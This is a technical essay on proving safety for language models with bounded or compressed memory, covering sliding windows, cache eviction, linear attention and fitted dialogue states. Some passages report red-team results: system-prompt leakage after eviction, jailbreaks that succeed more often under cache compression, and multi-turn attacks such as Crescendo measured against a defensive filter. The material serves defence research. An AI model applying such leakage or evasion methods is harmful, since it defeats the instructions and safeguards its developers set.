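
A token mask sets the probabilities of chosen tokens to zero. In the toy model, blocking b in the window abb makes the seven safe windows invariant, even though b still has a positive probability everywhere else. The model reaches abb about once in 10,000 tokens and would then generate b 1% of the time, so the mask changes about one token in a million.

Sometimes the mask has to act earlier. If bba were unsafe as well as bbb, abb would be a dead end, because either next token would produce an unsafe context. The mask would have to block b after any single b. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) gives the general condition. A controller can keep a process inside a safe set forever with positive probability only if the set contains a "weakly absorbing" subset, which is a subset that the process can be kept inside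 by some choice of inputs.

An end token removes the dead ends if stopping always counts as safe. The mask can then force the text to end whenever every other token would lead to an unsafe window, so the set of all safe texts becomes invariant. But a mask that ends every reply immediately also satisfies this guarantee, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that replies are useful.

Of these changes to the sampler, a mask is the most direct way to obtain a usable invariant set, because the designer chooses which transitions to remove. But like the filters described earlier, a mask needs a rule that a program can check.

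### Always choosing the likeliest token

Greedy decoding is deterministic, so a given window always leads to the same next window. Since there are finitely many windows, the model must eventually return to one it has already visited, and it then repeats the same cycle. Pakniyat proves this and attributes the repetitive loops of greedy decoding to it. But the proof allows the first repeated window to take as long as 10⁴⁸¹⁴ tokens to appear in GPT-2 small, so it cannot explain why a loop would appear early.

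The windows visited from one prompt, including the cycle, form an invariant set. If they are all safe, the model stays safe forever from that prompt. One can check this by running the model until a window repeats, if that happens soon enough. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) studied a related process in which a model repeatedly reprocesses whole texts. Some runs soon repeated an earlier text exactly, while others kept producing new text throughout the experiment.

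A cycle can also be unsafe. For a two-token vocabulary and windows of three tokens, Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, counts 19 possible cycles that visit no window twice. Eight of them pass through bbb. The result also covers only one prompt at a time. Changing a word in the prompt may lead to a different cycle, and a new user message interrupts the old one.

### Bounding the probability instead

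When an unsafe window is reachable but unlikely, a probabilistic barrier certificate can still bound the risk. Mazouz and colleagues, for example, use a time-varying family of functions for moving obstacles. Their simpler starting point has a single function B and the same allowance c ≥ 0 at every step. B is never negative, is at least 1 on unsafe states, and is at most α on starting states. From any safe state, its expected value rises by at most c in one step.

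Let p be the probability that the system becomes unsafe within H steps. Imagine freezing each run at the moment it becomes unsafe, so that B stops changing. The expected value of B starts at no more than α and rises by at most c per step, so after H steps it is at most α + cH. Runs that became unsafe have B ≥ 1, and all others have B ≥ 0, so the expected value is also at least p. Therefore

p ≤ α + cH.

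For the original toy model, without an end token, B can depend on how many b's the window ends with.

| Window ends in | B now | Expected B after the next token | Expected rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| exactly one b | 0.0001 | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | 0 |
| exactly two b's | 0.01 | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0 |
| three b's (unsafe) | 1 | Run is frozen | – |

The starting window aaa has B = 0, so α = 0, and the largest expected rise in B per token is c = 0.000001. The certificate therefore bounds the risk at 0.1 per cent over 1,000 tokens, which is almost exactly the true figure. Over a million tokens the bound reaches 100 per cent, which is useless, although the true risk is 63 per cent.

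If c = 0, the bound no longer depends on the number of steps. Oumer and colleagues use such certificates, in which the expected value of B never rises, to bound the risk over unlimited time. No such certificate can give the original toy model a bound below 100 per cent, because its true long-run risk is 100 per cent. With the end token, one can. It sets B to 0 for texts that have ended safely, to about 0.00099 for windows that end in a, to 0.00109 after one b, to 0.011 after two and to 1 for bbb. The exact values are the probabilities of ever writing bbb from each window, so the average of B over the next token equals its current value. The model therefore stays safe forever with a probability of about 99.9 per cent.

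The quality of these bounds depends on the function B. In a one-dimensional example from Oumer and colleagues, the best cubic polynomial their solver found proved a safety probability of 0.6 per cent, while a polynomial of degree ten proved 38.9 per cent for the same system.

For a language model, the condition on the expected rise is easy to check at one window if B is easy to compute, because one run of the model gives the probabilities of all 50,257 next tokens and the expected value is a weighted sum. Proving the condition for every window is hard. The toy certificate requires that the probability of b never exceed 0.01. In a real model, most tokens have no such ceiling, because a user who asks the model to repeat a phrase may push the probability of the next word close to 1. A filter could impose the ceiling, but it could just as easily forbid the token in the dangerous window, which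 would make the safe set invariant with certainty.

### Rules that outlive the window

The window of the last T tokens passes two parts of the test for fixed-size states. The current window and the new token determine the next window. The window also exactly determines the next-token probabilities, because the model recomputes everything from it. This is an advantage over methods that use a single hidden vector.

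Whether the safety part holds depends on the rule. It holds for a ban on a phrase of up to T tokens, because the whole phrase is in the window when the model completes it, but not for a rule that depends on deleted text.

Suppose that a 200-token prompt to GPT-2 small begins with a 50-token instruction never to reveal a project's code name. The 825th new token pushes the first token of the instruction out of the window, and the 874th pushes out the last. After that, two conversations with the same last 1,024 tokens share a state, even if only one of them began with the instruction. If the model then writes the code name in both, it breaks the rule only in the conversation that began with the instruction.

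The loss also affects the model's behaviour, since the instruction it is supposed to follow is no longer in its context. Truncation deletes the beginning of the instruction first, which may briefly change its meaning, for example from "Never tell the user the code name" to "tell the user the code name".

Running totals have the same problem. Under the earlier $100 spending limit, an agent could spend $60 early in a conversation and another $60 after the first purchase has left the window. The agent has then spent $120, but no window contains more than $60 of spending. Assuming the worst case for the deleted text would again repair the proof, but the agent could then buy nothing once the window was full.

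A designer can protect the first instruction by pinning it, so that the system always keeps the opening 50 tokens and deletes from the middle. The state is then the pinned text plus the most recent 974 tokens. Full-support sampling can still produce every possible sequence of 974 tokens after the instruction, so a mask is still necessary. Pinning the opening also doesn't protect an instruction that the user gives halfway through the conversation. The system could pin that one too, but each pinned instruction leaves less room for recent text, and enough of them would fill the window.

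## Do sliding windows and cache eviction do better?

Sliding windows and cache eviction both stop the cache from growing, but neither gives a usable invariant set under ordinary sampling. A model with a sliding window in every layer behaves like one that truncates its context, but with a much longer window. With eviction, a single old entry can stay in the cache and affect the output for ever. In experiments, eviction often removed the instructions or facts that safe behaviour depended on.

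### How far back a sliding window reaches

In sliding-window attention, each token reads only the W most recent cache entries in each layer, including its own. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2023) describes a model that does this in all 32 layers, with W = 4,096. Its cache is a rolling buffer in which the entry for position i goes into slot i mod W and overwrites the entry from W positions earlier.

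Information from an overwritten entry can remain in newer ones. Suppose a model has two layers and W = 3, and is reading the tokens a b c d e f. To process f, layer 2 reads its entries for d, e and f. Its entry for d comes from d's hidden vector after layer 1, which layer 1 computed by reading its own entries for b, c and d. The output after f therefore depends on the five tokens from b to f, although each layer reads only three entries per token.

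Every layer extends the reach by another W − 1 tokens, so with L layers the output depends on the last

L(W − 1) + 1

tokens. For L = 32 and W = 4,096, that is 32 × 4,095 + 1 = 131,041. Jiang and colleagues give the theoretical span as approximately 131,000.

Between tokens, the model needs only the latest W − 1 entries in each layer, because the next token adds its own entry. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya, 2026) reports a matching measurement, in which Mistral 7B's cache stopped growing at 4,095 positions. Each position takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536 numbers, so the state has about 268 million coordinates. In exact arithmetic, the last 131,040 tokens determine all of them.

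The last W tokens, such as the last 4,096, fail the update part of the test for fixed-size states, because their cache entries can depend on earlier tokens. In the small example, the texts b c d e and z c d e end in the same three tokens, but the layer-2 entry for d differs because d attends to b in one text and z in the other. A system that truncates the text avoids this problem by recomputing every entry from the tokens it keeps.

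### A longer window with the same problem

The rolling cache has a fixed number of coordinates with bounded values, and once it is full, the same update rule applies at every step. But a search for a quadratic certificate would have about 200 times as many unknowns as one for GPT-2 small's full context.

Full-support sampling causes the same problem here as under truncation. Any non-empty invariant set contains the cache of every text of 131,040 tokens, including unsafe texts. A token mask can remove this problem, but a mask that bans a phrase needs only a small monitor, so the proof doesn't use the bounded cache.

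In practice, the model seems to use much less than its theoretical reach. Kannekanti and colleagues hid a five-digit number in filler text and asked Mistral 7B for it at the end. The model answered correctly in all 72 trials where the number was within 4,089 tokens of the end, and in none of the 62 where it was 4,098 or more tokens away. When they turned the window off without changing the weights, the model found the number at every distance they tested in 8,000-token prompts, so the window causes the limit. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* explains this mathematically. Averaging dilutes old information, and because each layer adds its output to the token's own hidden vector, the influence of distant tokens decays exponentially. The effective reach therefore stays on the order of W, regardless of the number of layers.

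A designer might therefore use the last 4,096 tokens as the state and treat everything older as a small disturbance. The proof would need an upper limit on that disturbance. A failed search for a five-digit number does not provide one, because older text might still change the tone of a reply or the odds of a particular word. A limit derived layer by layer would probably be too loose to use, as the Lipschitz bounds for whole transformers were.

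The gap between theoretical and effective reach also affects whether a model can follow a rule given earlier in the context. Suppose a user forbids the model to mention a name and then adds 5,000 tokens of other text. The last 131,040 tokens still contain the instruction, so a state made of those tokens can distinguish an allowed reply from a forbidden one. But Mistral 7B can probably no longer recover the instruction. Such a state would suit a filter that enforces the rule, but a certificate for the unfiltered model would have to account for the model probably being unable to use the rule.

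### One global layer brings the growth back

Mistral AI dropped the sliding window in version 0.2 of the model. Other developers keep it in many "local" layers and let the remaining "global" layers read the whole text. Sebastian Raschka, who writes guides to language-model design, lists Gemma 3 and OLMo 3 among the models with sliding windows and says a careful mix of local and global layers can save a lot of memory with little loss of quality.

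A single global layer undoes the benefit for a certificate. In a model with Mistral 7B's dimensions, the layer would store 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers per token. After 131,040 tokens, it would hold 268 million numbers, as many as the whole rolling cache of the original model, and it would keep growing. The formula for the reach would also no longer apply, because any token could affect any later one through the global layer.

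Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Transformers*, show how long such effects can last. Their smallest example has one global layer and two tokens. If p is the share of token 1 in the text so far, the model writes token 1 next with probability

½ × (1 + tanh(c(2p − 1))),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and c falls as the sampling temperature rises. With c = 2 and p = 0.6, the probability is 0.69, so an early majority tends to grow. The share of token 1 eventually settles near 0.98 or near 0.02, and chance events early in the text can decide which. With c = 0.5, it settles at 0.5 from any start.

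Blumer and colleagues prove a similar result for transformers with many layers, both local and global. Above a model-specific temperature, the long-run mix of cache entries does not depend on the prompt. This convergence does not make a model safe. The proof assumes bounded logits, which keep every token's probability above a fixed positive floor whatever the global layers hold, so a short unsafe phrase will almost surely appear if generation never stops.

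A global layer can also change a model's behaviour at lengths it was not trained on. When Kannekanti and colleagues turned off Mistral 7B's window, which made every layer global, the model failed all 30 trials at 16,000 and 32,000 tokens and produced degenerate text, even when the number was only about 1,650 tokens from the end. With the window on, it still found every number inside the window at those lengths. A certificate for every length would have to cover these failures as well as normal operation.

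### Entries that never leave

Cache eviction sets a budget of B entries and deletes an entry whenever the cache exceeds it, without recomputing the others. According to Singh, StreamingLLM permanently keeps the first few tokens, along with a sliding window of recent ones, while H2O keeps the entries with the highest accumulated attention, which is the sum of the attention weights they have received so far. *KV-Rescue* (2026) formulates score-based eviction as a rule that keeps the B highest-scoring entries, and notes that the model cannot read an evicted entry again unless the system recomputes or retrieves it.

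A deleted token has no further effect under truncation, but after eviction the surviving entries still contain information from deleted tokens. H2O might keep the entry for the 300th token through a million more tokens if its score stays high, and each new token could attend to it, so no fixed number of recent tokens is guaranteed to determine the cache. StreamingLLM is easier to analyse because ordinary tokens eventually stop having any effect, as they do with a sliding window, and only the permanent ones keep their influence.

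A single cache entry from the start of a conversation can affect whether a model still produces intelligible speech much later. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) tested Moshi and PersonaPlex, two models that can listen and speak at the same time. Every run ended in gibberish when the system kept none of the initial cache entries, but no run did when it kept the first one. Keeping up to 127 more made no difference. The researchers also tried keeping a single later entry instead, at nine different positions, and each position failed in at least one run.

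### Scores belong to the state

Suppose two H2O caches hold the same entries, x and y, and the next step must delete one of them. In one cache their scores are 5 and 1, and in the other 1 and 5. If the new attention weights are too small to change which score is lower, H2O deletes y from the first cache and x from the second. The entries alone do not determine the next cache, so the state must include the scores and the update rule must include the eviction rule.

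Scores take up little space. With Mistral 7B's dimensions, one score for each key-value head in each layer adds 256 numbers to the 65,536 for each token. But the scores have no upper limit. An entry that receives a weight of 0.1 from every new token has a score of 100 after 1,000 tokens and 100,000 after a million. Sample points therefore cannot cover every possible score, even though the number of coordinates is fixed. A modified rule could multiply each old score by 0.99 before adding a weight of at most 1, which would keep every score at or below 100.

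Deletion also makes the cache update discontinuous. If two entries score 3.000 and 3.001, changing one score by 0.002 can change which entry is deleted, and the next cache may be very different. No Lipschitz constant bounds such a jump, so the designer would have to prove the step condition separately for each entry that might be deleted, much as Prajna and Jadbabaie treat the jumps of a hybrid system.

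A simpler proof assumes that any unprotected entry may disappear at any step. It needs no scores and remains valid if the eviction rule changes, but it cannot rely on unprotected information.

### The rotary phase

Eviction can also hide the current position. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token, but many newer models, including Mistral 7B, use rotary position embeddings. These split each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotate each pair by a fixed angle θ per token, so a key at position p turns by pθ and a query at position t by tθ. Their dot product then depends on their positions only through the distance between them, t − p.

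If the cache stores keys after rotation, the model also needs the angle by which to rotate the next query. Suppose θ is 90 degrees and the cache holds the key (1, 0) from position 0. The same unrotated query, (1, 0), scores 0 against this key at position 1, −1 at position 2, 0 at position 3 and 1 at position 4, so the output may change even though the key does not.

A full cache reveals the position through its number of entries. After eviction, a cache may hold 1,000 entries at both token 2,000 and token 2,001, so the state needs another variable. Blumer and colleagues need one too, because they describe the global cache by the proportions of different entries, which do not reveal how many there are. They use the rotary phase ω, a list of the current angles, which updates by

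ω' = ω + θ (mod 2π).

Including ω in the state keeps the update rule the same at every step. Otherwise, the rule changes with time, and a certificate must hold for every possible phase. A designer cannot list all the phases, because a pair that turns by one radian per token never returns to exactly the same angle. But each angle stays between 0 and 2π, and a head with 128 numbers has only 64 angles, so the phase adds few coordinates and does not make the state grow with each token.

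Blumer and colleagues note that local layers do not need the phase, because the order of entries in the rolling buffer gives the distances. But a first token that is never evicted needs the phase if the system keeps original positions, because its distance from the newest token increases with every token.

| Design | Cache size | How long an old token can matter | State besides the entries and their order |
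|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation with recomputation | Bounded | Until it leaves the window | Nothing |
| Sliding window in every layer | Bounded | For L(W − 1) + 1 tokens | Nothing |
| Local and global layers | Grows | For ever | Nothing, since the length gives the phase |
| First tokens plus a window | Bounded | For ever, if it is one of the first | Rotary phase |
| Highest accumulated attention | Bounded | For as long as its entry survives | Scores and rotary phase |

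### Keeping an instruction is not enough

An eviction rule can permanently keep the cache entries of an important instruction, much as pinning keeps its text under truncation. The set of caches containing those entries is then invariant, which is trivial to prove at every length. But this guarantees only that the instruction stays in the cache, and whether it is obeyed still depends on the model or a filter.

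A protected entry may also stop being useful. *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics* (Ananthanarayanan, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2026) describes two ways compression makes models fail. Either every attention head loses the tokens that contain the answer, or the tokens survive but the heads attend so uniformly that the model cannot use them. Across the Llama and Qwen models tested, invented answers rose sharply when compression removed about 90 per cent of the cache.

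### Instructions that eviction removes

Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, tested whether models still keep their instructions secret after eviction. They gave Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B a system prompt (the developer's instructions that precede a conversation) containing an order not to disclose the instructions and a task instruction from one of 541 test prompts. They compressed the system prompt with five methods, including StreamingLLM and H2O, then asked the model to repeat all its instructions. They measured leakage by how much of the instruction text reappeared in the reply in the same order.

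When the secrecy order came first, the models kept following the task instruction well, but they leaked more as compression increased. The methods that best preserved the task instruction had deleted more of the secrecy order. At very high compression, leakage fell again because the models had lost the text they would have revealed. When the task instruction came first, the models quickly got worse at following it.

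This matters for a certificate because a leak depends on both the secret and the order to keep it. Deleting the order while keeping the secret produces a leak, but deleting both may not. A state that records only the number of remaining entries cannot distinguish these cases.

Chen, Geh and colleagues tried two remedies. One protects chosen words of the secrecy instruction, and the other deletes the same fraction of each instruction. They scored each remedy by averaging the gain in task accuracy and the fall in leakage, over compression rates from 40 to 70 per cent. For StreamingLLM on Llama3, protecting words scored 0.196 and equal deletion scored 0.220. For H2O on the same model, the scores were only 0.020 and 0.006. Both remedies require someone to mark where each instruction begins and ends. The experiments compressed a fixed prompt before generation, so they did not test repeated eviction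 during a long conversation.

The system must usually choose what to delete before it is clear what will matter. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, built 100 conversations of 30 rounds in which a user mentions facts such as a drug allergy in passing. With a full cache, Qwen2.5-7B recalled 97 per cent of the facts at the end. With the cache limited to 20 per cent of its full size, recall depended on whether the eviction rule could use the final question to choose what to delete. With SnapKV, the model recalled 83 per cent of the facts when the rule could use the question and 1 per cent when it could not. With each of the other four eviction methods, the model recalled nothing when the rule could not use the question.

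The size of the budget explains much of this. A typical conversation filled 161 blocks of eight tokens, of which the system kept 32. It reserved about 25 of those for the first and most recent tokens, leaving about seven for blocks with high scores. Under H2O, the blocks that held a fact ranked between 16th and 59th, too low to be kept. Recall under H2O rose to 43 per cent with a budget of 40 per cent, and to 96.5 per cent with a budget of 80 per cent, which saves little memory. In 99 per cent of failures, the assistant asked the user for the missing fact instead of inventing one. That makes the loss less dangerous, but the assistant still lacks the fact it needs to give safe advice.

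### Refusals under eviction

Refusals of harmful requests sometimes survive eviction better than instructions do. In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B safety instructions, 2,048 tokens of harmless filler and then one of 200 harmful requests. After the model read the prompt, they evicted all but the first four cache entries and the last 30 per cent.

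A keyword filter that looks for stock refusal phrases classified 98.0 per cent of replies as refusals with the full cache and 80.5 per cent after eviction. A trained classifier put the figures at 99.0 and 99.5 per cent. A person who read the 56 replies on which the two disagreed agreed with the classifier in 53 cases. The model was mostly still declining to help, but in different words. A certificate that used the keyword filter to define its unsafe set would have treated many safe replies as unsafe.

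Keeping 64 initial entries instead of four raised the keyword count to 87.5 per cent, and keeping 128 brought no further gain. SnapKV left the count at 98.0 per cent. The count fell by 20 points even when the prompt had no safety instructions, so losing them does not explain the change in wording. The request stayed in the cache because it came at the end of the prompt, and the tendency to refuse it probably comes from training. An instruction to keep a particular secret, by contrast, exists only in the context.

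Eviction weakened refusals in other tests. On 200 requests from the official HarmBench set, the same study found that the classifier's refusal rate fell from 97.0 to 92.5 per cent. Ni and Lao (2026), in *AnchorKV*, attacked Llama-3.1-8B with prompts designed to defeat its safety training. FastKV, a compression method set to keep 25 per cent of tokens, raised the attacks' success rate from 44.0 to 50.6 per cent when the same model wrote the prompts, and from 29.9 to 63.2 per cent when another model wrote them. Ni and Lao suggest that the misleading parts of such prompts attract attention and push the harmful words out of the cache, leaving the model with too little evidence to refuse. If so, an attacker can influence which tokens are evicted as well as the text, and a certificate must allow for both. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested compression on tasks ranging from arithmetic to safety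 and found that the damage depends on the task, so good results on ordinary benchmarks are weak evidence that safety behaviour survives.

*Error Certificates for KV-Cache Eviction via Randomized Design* (2026) instead describes a system that estimates the error from eviction as it runs and retrieves deleted text when the estimate reaches a threshold. On ten long conversations, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.297 on factual questions with a full cache. Under heavy compression, the three models tested scored between 0.06 and 0.11 with ordinary eviction, while retrieval brought Qwen2.5-7B back to 0.297. The system must keep the deleted text somewhere, so its full state still grows. Its certificate covers only the error from eviction at the moment of the check and does not limit what the model may write afterwards.

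## Can a summary state stand in for the cache?

A summary can stand in for the cache if the model reads nothing else about the past. Models with a fixed-size memory meet this condition, as do agents that replace their old context with a written summary. In both cases the state is well defined, but it may lack a fact that a safety rule depends on. Experiments show that written summaries often drop the user's instructions. If researchers instead fit a summary from outside the model, the model's replies can also depend on things the summary leaves out.

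### Models with a fixed-size memory

Ordinary attention has to keep every key, because softmax compares the new query with all of them. Linear attention leaves out the softmax. In its simplest form, the output for a query q is the sum of (q · k)v over all tokens so far, so the model can add up everything except q in advance. It stores the total in a matrix S and updates it with each token:

S' = S + k vᵀ

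The matrix k vᵀ contains the product of every number in k with every number in v, and the output is qᵀS. With GPT-2 small's dimensions, S would have 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers per head, or 589,824 over all 144 heads. An ordinary cache reaches that size after 32 tokens and keeps growing, while S stays the same size however long the text gets.

These matrices and the latest token's final hidden vector pass two parts of the test for fixed-size states. Together they determine the next token's probabilities, and the matrices and the next token determine the next state. Each step maps a 590,592-dimensional space to itself, so the barrier argument applies without modification or approximation.

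Selective state space models such as Mamba also update a fixed-length state. They multiply the state by one matrix, then add the new input multiplied by another. Both matrices depend on the input, which lets the model keep some information and discard the rest. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) credits this selection with a significant improvement in recall.

A fixed number of coordinates does not guarantee a finite check, because S can still grow without limit. This happens under the plain update if the same k and v keep arriving, since it adds the same matrix every time. Many newer designs shrink the old state before adding to it. If they multiply it by at most 0.99 and no entry of k vᵀ exceeds c in size, the entries of S stay within c/(1 − 0.99) = 100c in size, so the set of matrices within that bound is invariant. The toy system x' = 0.5x + w stays within 0.4/(1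 − 0.5) = 0.8 for the same reason.

*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) describes a similar bound by Thapliyal, for a classifier built on a linear state space model. If each number in the input may shift by up to δ, the state shifts by at most δ‖B‖/(1 − ‖A‖). Here A multiplies the old state, B multiplies the input, and ‖A‖ must be below 1. The bound does not cover selective models, and Thapliyal checked the certificates only at a finite length.

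Bounds like these limit the size of the numbers in the state, but we can infer little about the text from them. They hold for every possible token, so the invariant box contains the state after every possible text, including unsafe text. A useful invariant set still requires a mask or filter, as it does under truncation.

Whether the state passes the safety part of the test depends on the rule. The earlier rule forbids sending a message after reading a private file. In a one-layer model with the plain update and no position information, reading and then sending adds the same two matrices to the state as sending and then reading. If both histories end with the same harmless token, they leave the same state, although only one broke the rule. The state is therefore enough to run the model exactly, but not to check the rule. Extra layers and decay usually make the two orders produce different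 states in a trained model, but a designer would have to prove that or run a separate monitor.

### What a fixed memory forgets

Suppose a head with two-dimensional keys stores the value (4, 0) under the key (1, 0) and the value (0, 4) under the key (0, 1). The query (1, 0) returns (4, 0). If a third token stores (0, 5) under the key (0.6, 0.8), the same query returns (4, 3), because the new key overlaps the first one. At most two keys can be mutually perpendicular in two dimensions, and at most 64 in a head of GPT-2 small's size.

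Trained models show the same decline. *Direct access attention* (2026) reports tests in which models had to recall stored facts. Softmax attention succeeded at every size because it keeps each fact separately. Linear attention and a selective state space model lost accuracy as the number of facts grew. Tripling the state space model's state only about doubled the number of facts it could handle before failing. The paper also cites a 2024 proof that a two-layer transformer can copy strings whose length grows exponentially with the model's size, which no model with a fixed-size state can do.

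Size alone does not explain the failures. At 16 bits each, 589,824 numbers could in principle encode about 604,000 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary without loss. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) reports that models the size of a single language-model layer can retain thousands of associations or tokens, and that ordinary training does not fully develop this ability. Extra training on recall closed the long-distance gap with a normally trained softmax model without enlarging the state. The design in *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) reads memory through a mixture of linear maps instead of one, and it approximated softmax attention better than a standard alternative at every state size tested.

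Such a model has to recall its standing instructions, among other things. A certificate requires those instructions to survive even the worst-case text, but these studies measure average performance. Le Mercier and colleagues, cited in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, found that short triggers can erase much of a Mamba model's state. An attacker might be able to erase an instruction this way while every number in the state stayed within its proven bounds.

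### Compressed caches

Some designs still store keys and values but merge the old ones. *Key-Value Means* (Goldstein, Singhal and Cheah, 2026) proposes a method that reads text in blocks of 256 tokens and leaves the most recent 512 tokens uncompressed. When a block drops out of that window, the model matches each token in the block to the row already in memory with the most similar key, then adds the token's key and value to that row's running sums. It rescales the rows before using them, so each acts as a weighted average of the tokens merged into it.

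The designer chooses how many rows the memory may have. One version always has 256. Another allows 16√N rows after N tokens, so it grows more slowly than an ordinary cache but never stops growing. In tests of finding a fact hidden in a long essay, the 256-row version had difficulty at very long contexts, while the growing version performed well.

Oomerjee and colleagues' Bottlenecked Transformer rewrites cache entries but does not reduce their number, so the cache keeps growing with the text. Whenever the model finishes a line of reasoning, a smaller transformer rewrites the entries for that line and a few older entries that the line attended to most. Oomerjee and colleagues report gains of up to 6.6 percentage points on mathematics tasks. Because old entries can change, a certificate would have to cover the rewriting as a separate kind of step.

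The table compares memory sizes per layer, counted in key-value pairs. The figures for Key-Value Means include the 512 uncompressed tokens.

| Memory | After 10,000 tokens | After 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention, 64-dimensional heads | Equivalent of 32 | Equivalent of 32 |
| Key-Value Means, 256 rows | 768 | 768 |
| Key-Value Means, 16√N rows | 2,112 | 16,512 |
| Bottlenecked Transformer | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
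| Ordinary cache | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The 256-row version has a fixed-length state, provided that the state also records the model's position in the current block, but it is still awkward to certify. A row's running sums can grow without limit as it absorbs tokens, and a designer cannot ignore their size because it determines how far the next token will move the average. A tiny change in a key can also send a token to a different row. Eviction scores cause both problems too.

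### A state fitted to conversations

Researchers can also leave the model's memory unchanged and build a separate summary. Hu, Robey and Liu (2026) do this in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* to stop attacks that spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. They treat each turn of dialogue as one time step. They describe dialogue as non-Markov because a model's reply depends on its memory of earlier turns as well as on the latest exchange, so they fit a hidden state that carries the information missing from that exchange.

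An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, converts the user's message on turn k into 768 numbers, uₖ, and the reply into another 768, zₖ. Two small neural networks, f and g, then define

xₖ = f(xₖ₋₁, uₖ) and zₖ = g(xₖ, uₖ), with x₀ = 0.

The state x also has 768 numbers and changes once per turn. Hu and colleagues trained the networks on attack conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, adjusting them until g's output was close to the real replies.

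Another network, h(xₖ₋₁, uₖ), assesses each message before the language model receives it. It predicts how GPT-4o, acting as a judge, would score the reply on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is unsafe. Its output is the probability of a 5 minus the probability of the likeliest safe score. The barrier function then takes the worst message that might come next:

φₖ(x) = max h(x, u) + η, over all u in Uₖ₋₁.

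Here Uₖ₋₁ is the set of reasonable next messages given the conversation so far, and η is a safety margin. A state counts as safe if φₖ(x) < 0.

Hu and colleagues prove that the language model stays safe for K turns if two conditions hold on every turn. The current state must satisfy φₖ(xₖ₋₁) < 0, and the next state must satisfy φₖ₊₁(f(xₖ₋₁, u)) < 0 for every message u in the set. This means no reasonable message can get an unsafe reply now or lead to a state where the next message could get one.

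The proof assumes that the fitted networks match the real conversation. It infers that a reply is safe if h predicts a safe score, which is valid only if the prediction is right. It also uses f to find the next state, which is valid only if f describes what the model will do. Hu and colleagues give no bound on either network's error.

One reason to expect errors in f is that it never receives the model's replies. Hu and colleagues assume that the same messages lead to consistent replies from run to run, but they test at a temperature of 0.7, where a model might refuse a request in one run and answer it in detail in another. Both runs then have the same x, even though the message "expand on step 3" could be dangerous only in the run where the model answered.

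The fitted state therefore passes the update part of the test, because f defines it, but fails the safety part. For the next-tokens part, a designer would have to list the messages a user might send, which Hu and colleagues acknowledge is hard in general. In training they assume that messages from known attack methods are the worst cases. The filter they deploy evaluates h only for the message that has just arrived, without computing the maximum, and blocks the message if h + η ≥ 0.

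As a defence, the filter works quite well. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o.

| Attack | No filter | η = 0 | η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 60.0 | 21.0 | 3.5 |
| Crescendo | 56.5 | 48.5 | 26.0 |
| Opposite-day | 72.5 | 64.5 | 32.5 |

It also helps models it was not trained on. With η = 0.001, ActorAttack's success rate fell from 35.5 to 4.0 per cent on GPT-5, and from 54.0 to 11.0 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Crescendo's success rate on Claude fell less, from 37.0 to 30.0 per cent.

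Llama-3-8B scored 66.0 per cent on the general-knowledge test MMLU without the filter, 64.5 per cent at η = 0 and 46.7 per cent at the stricter threshold, η = 0.001. Hu and colleagues counted every blocked question as wrong, so the stricter filter must have blocked about three in ten of the questions that the model would have answered correctly. They recommend η = 0.0005 as a compromise.

This drop is surprisingly large, given that h ranges from −1 to 1 and the threshold moved by only 0.001. Evidently many harmless questions score just below zero. Some turns of real attacks do too. In one conversation that ends with a robbery plan, h was −0.0010 and −0.0011 on two turns the judge rated safe, and 0.0002 on the turn that produced the plan. An error in h of little more than 0.001 would hide the difference.

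Hu and colleagues also tested an attacker who draws three versions of each message and sends the one with the highest h. With the filter at η = 0, this raised Crescendo's success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo only from 43.0 to 43.5 per cent. But the filter blocks messages with a high h, so an attacker trying to get past it would look for a low h, and the test provides little evidence about that threat.

A theorem about the real conversation would have to allow for errors in f. *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics* (2025) shows how to do this for systems whose equations have a known form but unknown coefficients. The method draws many sets of coefficients consistent with the data, uses some to construct a certificate and tests it on the others. This gives a probabilistic guarantee that accounts for the uncertainty in the coefficients. Nobody knows the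 form of the equations for a dialogue, so the method does not carry over directly.

### How small errors build up

The damage from an imperfect update depends on whether later steps shrink or enlarge the errors. Let Eₙ be the distance between the fitted state and the true one after n steps. Suppose the fitted update adds an error of at most e at each step, and the true update stretches any distance by a factor of at most a. Then

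Eₙ₊₁ ≤ aEₙ + e.

Starting from no error, the bound is e after one step, e(1 + a) after two and e(1 + a + a²) after three. Adding up the series for n steps gives

Eₙ ≤ e(aⁿ − 1)/(a − 1),

or simply ne if a = 1.

With e = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the error bound is 0.01 for a = 0.9, exactly 1 for a = 1, and about 2,096 for a = 1.01. If the nearest unsafe state is a distance of 1 away, a certificate can allow for the error at a = 0.9 with a small safety margin. The bound at a = 1 uses up the whole distance, and the bound at a = 1.01 makes the certificate worthless.

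The bound is much smaller over fewer steps, which is an advantage of working in turn time. The attacks that Hu and colleagues tested last at most eight turns by default. Over eight steps, a = 1.01 gives a bound of 0.0083, and even a = 2 gives 0.255. However, e is likely to be larger for a whole turn than for a single token.

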